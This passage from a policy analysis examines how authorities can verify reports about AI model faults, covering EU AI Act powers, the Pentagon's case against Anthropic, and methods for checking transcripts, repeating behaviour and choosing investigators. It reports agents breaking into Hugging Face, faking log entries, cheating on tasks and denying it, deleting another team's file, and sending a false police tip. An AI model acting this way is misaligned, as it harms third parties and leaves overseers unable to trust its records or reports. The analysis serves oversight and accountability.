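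Each extra screen also rejects some true reports. After two screens, the authority has rejected about four of the original 20. It should keep the rejected reports on file, since a second report about the same fault could make the first more credible.

### The steps in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar sequence for general-purpose models. The lowest step is a downstream provider's complaint, which must be "duly reasoned" under Article 89. A complaint does not oblige the AI Office to do anything to the developer.

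Article 90 gives more weight to a scientific panel of independent experts, who advise the AI Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. This standard is close to reasonable suspicion, with the advantage that panel members must be independent of AI developers. Ostrey can't issue an alert itself, but it could send its evidence to the panel.

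Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and other information it needs to check whether a developer is complying, even if it does not suspect a breach. It must explain the request's legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and warn the developer that it can be fined for wrong or misleading answers. Article 91's standard is looser than the one in the table above, so a competitor's weak complaint could lead to a large demand for records. The Commission can limit that risk by starting with a few narrow questions.

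Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model when the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can appoint outside experts for the evaluation and require access to the model, including its source code.

Article 93 of the Act gives the Commission its strongest powers over a model. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. These measures need only be "necessary and appropriate", although a recall could do far more damage than an order to reduce a risk. EU courts would probably expect stronger evidence for a recall anyway, because EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. The Commission could remove the doubt by publishing its own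 standard of evidence.

Article 94 gives developers the procedural rights that companies have under EU product safety rules. The Commission must give reasons for a measure and normally allow the company at least ten working days to respond. In an urgent case it can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and promptly review the measure. Before imposing a fine, it must send the company its preliminary findings.

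#### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

By early December 2026, the Commission's inquiries into the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had not gone beyond requests for information, according to Stanciuc. Bot Mutiny reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

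The evidence already goes well beyond reasonable suspicion, because both companies have admitted that the break-ins happened. The Commission was right to ask for records, and would have been right to do so even if no one had complained. A fine would require different evidence. People familiar with the inquiries told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. To prove that, the Commission would need to know what each company expected its agents to do and which precautions it took before the tests. It might find this in emails and test plans, but not in a log of the break-in.

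More facts may also not settle whether the Act's research exemption covers these tests. If it does, even perfect evidence of carelessness would not justify a fine. The Commission should resolve that legal question before it makes the companies produce records it may not need.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or interfere with the government's technology. The designation arose from a contract dispute rather than a competitor's report, but it is relevant because two courts examined the evidence for a severe measure against an AI developer and reached opposite conclusions.

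Anthropic let the military use Claude, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave the company until 5 p.m. on the 27th to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, although the Pentagon had warned that it would then designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use a different law to force it to supply Claude as essential to national security.

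On the 27th, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and announced that military contractors could not do any business with the company. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and Anthropic received it by email the next day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

#### What the evidence was

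The government's analysis was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whom the White House later asked to design a process for reporting AI incidents. Michael dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. He argued that Anthropic could switch off Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also complained that Anthropic had been increasingly hostile in the press.

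Michael had been negotiating the disputed contract with Anthropic, but the Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from a different official, the under secretary for intelligence. An authority would make a similar mistake if it let Ostrey's engineers decide whether Ostrey's report about Larkfield was true.

Judge Rita Lin examined the memo in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026). Anthropic had submitted evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it. The government did not contradict this evidence. It dropped the claim about interference during operations and argued instead that Anthropic might hide sabotage in a future version. Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same, and that the Pentagon decides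 when to install new versions.

Lin found that Anthropic could have "readily dispelled" the Pentagon's misunderstanding if officials had raised it beforehand. Officials could have tested the memo's main claim by asking the company one question. Instead, in less than a week, they went from negotiating a contract to taking one of the most severe measures available.

The law also required Hegseth to consider less drastic measures. The record contained statements that none were available but did not discuss any. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon could have used its ordinary powers to remove Anthropic's products. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, broken the law on supply-chain risks and denied the company a fair chance to respond. Michael emailed Anthropic on 4 March that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which made the claim of an unacceptable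 danger harder to believe.

#### Why the appeals court disagreed

The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review designations under that law. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its decision. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad.

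Lin had given a milder account of what appear to be the same events. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but before the designation, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

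The two courts differed mainly on what the government had to prove. The law that Lin applied concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system, while the law before the appeals court covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" one. The majority held that someone can manipulate a system without any bad motive, so it was enough that Anthropic might enforce its own restrictions.

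Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had aimed the second law at "nefarious actors" who use deception. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that she had told the lawyers in May that she saw no evidence of malice. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the majority's reading could turn ordinary licence terms into a security risk. CCIA, a technology trade group, supported Anthropic in the case, but its concern follows directly from the majority's definition.

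A high standard of evidence would therefore have protected Anthropic very little under the majority's reading. Anthropic openly said it would keep its restrictions, so the government could have proved this beyond any doubt. An AI law needs to define the danger narrowly as well as set a standard of proof. If a law let officials restrict any agent that "might act unexpectedly", Ostrey could supply clear and convincing evidence against nearly every agent on the market, including its own.

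The judges also disagreed about urgency. The second law lets the Pentagon delay notice when an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, and the majority was satisfied that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards. Lin, applying the Constitution to the other designation, found no emergency that justified acting without a hearing first. Secrecy didn't justify it either, because the government had put its entire record on the court's public docket.

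The appeals court had already refused in April to suspend the designation during the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of judges managing the military's AI supply during a war. Anthropic had estimated that the government's actions as a whole could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. Courts may well be right to give the military more discretion during a war, but that makes it more important for officials to check the facts themselves.

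#### Where the case stands

Supporters of the designation have a reasonable practical concern. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders need to know whether a tool will work. That is a good reason to buy a different tool, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do, but a weaker reason to label the supplier a potential saboteur.

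On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The September decision was still the latest ruling in mid-November. Morse predicts that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). This forecast is weakly supported because it relies on only three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive.

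A competitor benefited from the dispute. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. Nothing in either court's account suggests that OpenAI asked for the designation, and some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But companies can see how much they may gain from a rival's trouble with the government, which gives them a reason to cause it.

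### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's draft bill would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks. The FRONTIER Act would set a similar threshold for suspending a model. Such a limit would make it much harder for Ostrey to get Larkfield's release put on hold because of stolen passwords. Based on the evidence now public, it would probably also have prevented the June order against Fable 5, since other models could produce the results that alarmed officials.

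The threshold suits a suspension or a ban but would be too high for the earlier steps, because officials often can't tell whether a danger is imminent until they have seen the developer's records or tested its model. If the threshold applied to those steps too, a developer could keep officials from learning about a catastrophic risk by refusing to answer questions.

Even for a suspension, requiring "imminent" harm could make officials act too late. Someone who steals a model's weights may not use them for months, but by then no order to the developer can get them back. A better test would be whether waiting for more evidence would make the harm impossible to prevent.

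Anthropic has twice been the target of sudden government action, so it would benefit directly from a high evidence threshold. Critics who already accuse the company of regulatory capture can object to the bill on that ground. The same threshold would also protect Anthropic's competitors, including small ones that could not survive a month without sales. Congress can judge the bill by applying it to past cases and asking which dangers officials would have had to leave alone.

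## How a report about a model can be independently verified

Officials can meet a high standard of evidence only if they can find out whether a report is true. Independent verification means someone with no stake in the reporter or the accused company checks the report. For a report about an AI model, the check has six steps: authenticate the transcript, identify the exact model, obtain the developer's records, repeat the behaviour, find its cause and judge how serious it is.

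### Authenticating the transcript

Suppose Ostrey sends officials a transcript in which Larkfield's agent uses a colleague's password. Anyone can type a fake transcript in a few minutes, and a screenshot is nearly as easy to alter. Officials should ask for the original file of the whole session, including its date, time and session number. Larkfield's servers will usually hold a record of the same session, and the two should match.

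The session number can also reveal who complained, because it leads to Ostrey's account. To keep Ostrey's name from Larkfield, officials can request 50 sessions, including Ostrey's, or search the records themselves at Larkfield's office. They need to act quickly, since a developer may delete its business customers' records after a few weeks.

A reporter can show that a file hasn't been altered since the day of the event by giving the authority its hash that day. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and it changes if anyone edits the file. The file could still have been false from the start. If Ostrey ran an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer has no record of the session, so officials have to rely on reproducing the model's behaviour.

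Officials can't verify a report about a model just by asking the model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

### Identifying the model and its settings

One product name can cover several versions of a model, and the same version can behave differently depending on settings such as the standing instructions a business gives it, the tools it can use and the safeguards that are switched on.

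About 95% of the agents involved in the break-in at Hugging Face were copies of an unreleased research model, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The others ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, but OpenAI had switched off its filters against hacking for the test. METR thought those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An official who tested only the public product might therefore have seen nothing like the attack and wrongly doubted Hugging Face's account.

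Ostrey should give the model's version and settings in its report, and officials should check them against Larkfield's records. Larkfield should keep that version available until the inquiry ends, because an update could remove the fault before anyone has tested for it.

### Obtaining the developer's records

A developer can hand over real records and still give a misleading picture by choosing which ones to share. Outsiders can deal with this by checking whether the records are complete, as they did in METR's inquiry. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had.

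The researchers then checked the larger set of transcripts for gaps. They took 100 random messages from a separate record, the board where the agents wrote to one another, and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents whose transcripts they had wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages, though many transcripts were missing small parts.

Officials could use the same method on Larkfield. If the company said it had supplied every session in which its agent opened a password store, officials could take 100 entries from a customer's access log and count how many appeared in Larkfield's records.

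Agents can also falsify the records. METR estimated that over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had faked. All the fakes it found were small and easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out subtler ones. This seems unusual so far. In METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of earlier cases, no agent took effective steps to erase evidence from its logs. Developers should still store logs where their agents can't access them.

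### Repeating the behaviour

A tester who runs the same task several times may never see a real fault, because models don't behave identically every time. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of independent runs, then

chance of seeing it at least once in n runs = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

To have a 95% chance of seeing it, the tester needs

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p), rounded up.

| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance that 20 runs all miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
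|---|---|---|
| 20% of runs | 1% | 14 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 2,995 |

Failing to reproduce a fault may therefore prove very little. Suppose officials give Ostrey's report a 50% chance of being true, and 20 test runs find nothing. If the fault would occur in 5% of runs, the chance that the report is true falls to 26%. If it would occur in only 0.1% of runs, the chance stays at about 50%. Larkfield could honestly announce that an independent laboratory had tried 20 times and found no problem, and customers would probably take this as proof that its agent was safe.

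Some real incidents are much rarer than one in a thousand. TechFeed reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had reached real organisations' systems. Someone repeating a random selection of those tests would need about 70,400 runs for a 95% chance of seeing this happen at least once.

A configuration error caused the Claude incidents by leaving a route to the internet open in a test environment that another company ran. A tester who recreated that error might see the behaviour far more often, so finding the right conditions can save thousands of runs.

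The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the tester uses a setting that makes the model give nearly the same answer each time, 59 runs may provide little more evidence than one. Changing details that shouldn't matter, such as file names, between runs gives a more varied sample.

More runs also create more chances for a false alarm. If an automated judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless runs, it would produce about 30 false alarms in 2,995 runs, while a fault with a 0.1% rate would appear about three times. So someone has to read the flagged runs. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, has used software to search old transcripts for cheating. According to NIST, its parent agency, people confirmed each reported case of successful cheating, but the software could have missed others.

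Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both people and AI judges can be unreliable at spotting cheating. Efroni therefore builds a known loophole into each task so that software can record whether the agent uses it. To check Ostrey's claim, a tester could put a dummy password in the test system and record every attempt to use it.

Reproducing a model's dangerous behaviour to verify a report can cause another incident. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker, August 2026) reported that agents had taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. Testers therefore need a sealed network and someone watching it. If a report claims that a model helps people make weapons, only staff the authority has cleared to handle such material should repeat the test.

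### Finding the cause

Even if Ostrey's transcript is real and the behaviour recurs, Larkfield's agent may not be at fault in the way Ostrey describes. The agent may have searched for passwords unprompted, or it may have followed a customer's instructions or commands that an outsider had hidden in a document. A competitor could provoke the behaviour and report it as spontaneous.

The cause affects how officials should classify the event, because the October 2026 US guidance excludes actions mainly directed by an adversary from its definition of a control incident. The cause also affects the repair. Larkfield might deal with hidden commands by filtering what its agent reads, but it would probably have to retrain an agent that stole passwords unprompted.

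To find the cause, officials need the complete session, including the standing instructions and every file or web page the agent read, because an extract could omit the passage that led to the behaviour. A tester can then repeat the task with neutral files that Ostrey did not supply. If the agent still uses passwords about as often, Ostrey's files did not cause the behaviour. If it stops, officials should ask Ostrey what was in the original files. Each comparison needs enough runs, since a fault that occurs 5% of the time will often not appear in 20 runs, just by chance.

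Sometimes the test is faulty. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reviewed 6,390 transcripts and found problems such as tools that did not work properly. Faulty tasks also contributed to the Hugging Face attack. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets may be impossible to break into by the permitted method, and METR found that agents given impossible tasks searched widely for ways to cheat. Although this does not excuse the break-in, other developers can check their own tests for impossible tasks.

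METR could not fully explain the attack. An OpenAI researcher said the company had trained its agents to cooperate in some situations, which might have made them more likely to join in. Investigating this was outside the scope OpenAI and METR had agreed on.

Fully explaining a fault would require much more access. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR says such an investigation could take weeks or months, but that narrower inquiries could establish the basic facts sooner. Officials can usually decide whether Ostrey's report is true without knowing how the fault arose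 in training.

### Judging severity

Severity depends on how much harm one event can do and how often it happens. An agent that uses a colleague's password to open a shared calendar has done little damage, while one that uses it to open the payroll system could expose every employee's bank details. Officials should also check whether someone could undo the damage and whether another safeguard would normally have stopped the agent.

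A short test can miss a fault that causes many incidents in use. If customers give Larkfield's agent a million tasks a day and it misuses a password in 0.1% of them, there will be 1,000 incidents a day, but a laboratory with time for only 20 runs would almost certainly see none. Officials are therefore more likely to find rare faults in Larkfield's usage records than through a new test, if Larkfield keeps those records and the law allows officials to search them.

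### Testing competitors in the same way

These steps could confirm everything in Ostrey's report and still leave officials with the false impression that only Larkfield has the fault. To correct that impression, the tester should run the same tasks on Ostrey's agent and several others, with the same tools, number of runs and rule for what counts as misusing a password. The tester should set the rules before the first run. The people who judge the results should not know which company's agent produced them.

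Gray Swan, a security startup, makes a similar comparison on a larger scale in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's tests measures how often 20 models cheat when carrying out ordinary tasks as agents. A model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeated each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

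| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

If the maker of Grok 4.7 reported Gemini 3.8 Flash for cheating, the report would be accurate. Officials would also learn from Gray Swan's results that Grok cheated in about half of its runs, so they would know to examine both products.

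Small differences in the scores mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan's data can separate the best models from the worst, but they can't reliably rank Claude against Gemini 4 Neon. An authority would need roughly 280 independent runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 5% fault rate from a 1% rate.

Averages can also hide where a fault occurs. A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first model might be safe for most customers and dangerous for a few. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, which helps, but officials could not learn from its scores how often an agent misuses passwords unless a scenario tested for that.

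Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train their models on them. This also stops outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. An authority could let a second laboratory inspect them in confidence.

Scores from different tests are hard to compare. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) notes that NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one hacking benchmark, while Kouremetis's own audit found it in 37.1% of successful runs. The two figures count different things, and scores also depend on the models and their instructions. When Kouremetis gave the models the strictest warning against cheating, the rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Ostrey could exploit this by comparing its own agent's score from a test with strict warnings to Larkfield's score from a test without them.

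### Who should do the checking

Government institutes, private evaluators and a separate public investigator could each check reports. Their independence depends on who pays them, who gives them access and who can stop them from publishing.

#### Government institutes

CAISI evaluates models and develops better ways to measure them, and the UK AI Security Institute does similar work. Both have technical staff, can handle government secrets, and don't need fees from developers. But their resources have differed widely. Congress provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, while Britain had announced £100 million for the task force that became its institute. Both bodies rely largely on developers' voluntary cooperation to test unreleased models.

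CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. If CAISI had found the order unnecessary, it would have contradicted its own department. The British institute belongs to a ministry that also tries to attract AI companies to the country. An institute can reduce these conflicts of interest by publishing its test results, without dangerous details, before ministers decide how to respond.

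Staff also move between governments and the companies those governments check. The contributor notes in the Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues show that one writer has since joined the California office that receives incident reports, another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Few people have the necessary skills, so a ban on such moves would leave the authority short of staff. The authority could instead keep new employees off cases about their former employers for a year or two, and ask all investigators to disclose shares and job offers.

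#### Private evaluators

METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it is less dependent on any one company than the free use might suggest.

A bigger difficulty is that the company controls access. OpenAI decided which dates METR could examine and could remove non-public information from its report. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report noted it. The researchers also admitted that they had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this had affected some decisions about drafting and redaction, but they stood by their findings. An evaluator that needs the accused company's permission to investigate will always have this worry,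 however honest its staff are.

METR also had far too much material for three people to read, so it gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the researchers did not notice for some time, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it deliberately. A verifier should use a model from a different developer where it can, and check a random sample of the model's work by hand.

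Private evaluators also hold secrets that attackers and competitors would like to see. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models. It believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive.

Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and an OpenAI model came first in the cheating test. These ties are a good reason for an authority to have someone else repeat the test before using the result against one of OpenAI's competitors, though they don't make the result wrong.

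#### A separate investigator, as in aviation

American aviation divides this work among three agencies. NASA receives confidential reports about safety problems, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes and enforces the rules, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents. The NTSB recommends changes but cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft.

The separation encourages people to cooperate. Wei and Heim explain that pilots and others trust NASA's system partly because NASA does not regulate airlines and can keep them anonymous. They add that a regulator may avoid asking for reports if it fears the reports will make it look bad. The NTSB has less reason to protect the FAA's reputation, so it can say when a rule or an inspection failed.

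In its part of the system, NASA does not normally investigate whether each report is true. That works when a pilot admits a mistake, but it would work badly when one competitor accuses another, as Ostrey does Larkfield. A confidential office could collect self-reports and near misses, and an investigator with access to records could check accusations.

The NTSB can demand documents and testimony. It lets the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline help with an investigation because they know the equipment best, but it writes the conclusions itself. In 2024 it stopped sharing information with Boeing about an investigation of a 737 MAX after the company gave journalists unpublished details. An AI investigator could work with Larkfield's engineers on similar terms. Ostrey could be a witness but shouldn't take part in the investigation, because it might learn Larkfield's secrets.

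The United States has no equivalent for AI. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who say that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. They want a federal body that can compel evidence and bring in outside specialists such as METR. Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited METR's. The EU comes closer because its AI Office can require access and appoint outside experts, although the office also enforces the law.

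| Verifier | Who pays | Access to the developer's records | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | US taxpayers | Mostly voluntary | Belongs to a department that can restrict models |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Mostly voluntary | Belongs to a ministry that courts AI companies |
| METR | Donors, with free use of developers' models | By agreement with the developer | Needs developers to invite it again |
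| Gray Swan | Its own business | Tests models from outside | Sells evaluations to developers |
| An AI version of the NTSB | Taxpayers, or a levy on all developers | Compulsory | Would hire many of its staff from developers |

A separate investigator would be expensive to keep ready for cases that might come only a few times a year. It could stay small if it hired METR or another evaluator for each case and gave that evaluator a legal right to see records, so that the evaluator no longer needed the accused company's permission. The investigator should choose and pay the evaluator, because the company would probably choose a lenient one.

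### What checking costs when machines write the reports

An AI agent can write a convincing report in seconds, but officials need much longer to check it. In *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, the public collection Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents that users posted online, which gives an idea of how many reports an authority might receive. At half an hour each, an official would need about 1,800 hours to read them all, or roughly a year of full-time work.

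Software rated 121 of those reports (3.4%) severe and 41% negligible. One official spending two days on each severe report would need about another year. This sorting makes the task manageable, but nobody has verified the reports, and the ratings are based only on what users wrote. A competitor who knew how the software worked could write every report to sound severe.

Officials should therefore automate the checks that do not depend on how a report is written. Software can query a developer's system to check whether a session number exists and whether the model version was in use on the reported date. It can also group reports about the same fault, so that a thousand copies take up one place in the queue. Limiting reports per account would be less effective, because Ostrey could open more accounts.

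A report can be false even if its author is not dishonest. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police while it was being tested. No competitor or prankster was behind the tip, so asking about the sender's motives would not have shown that it was false.

An AI authority could receive false reports in the same way if an agent found its online form during a test. Developers should block such forms in their test systems. The authority could also ask a person to confirm each report before an official reads it, for instance by replying to an email or answering a phone call. Agents may be able to do both, so a confirmation is weaker evidence than a matching record from the developer. People who can't confirm immediately should still be able to warn of an emergency.

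### When waiting is dangerous

If the harm is still happening, officials should act before all six steps are complete. The agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, nine days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own models. According to METR, agents also compromised OpenAI's own systems between 13 and 19 July. An investigation lasting weeks would have ended too late to help anyone limit the attack.

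Some useful steps don't require proof of who is responsible. When Hugging Face published its account, an authority could have passed the technical details to other companies that might be targets. It could also have asked every large developer to check whether its agents had been contacting Hugging Face. OpenAI might have found the cause a few days earlier, and the innocent developers would have lost a few hours of work.

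If an agent is about to delete a hospital's records, officials may need to impose a temporary restriction before they know how often the fault occurs or what caused it. One authentic record of the event can establish the danger, even if a laboratory would need thousands of runs to reproduce the fault.

A competitor could call every report urgent to avoid scrutiny. But an attack in progress normally has a victim, and officials can contact the victim without relying on the reporter. If Ostrey says Larkfield's agent is inside a hospital's network, an official can call the hospital within minutes. If the hospital's staff can see the agent in their systems, the official should call Larkfield immediately and have the agent stopped.
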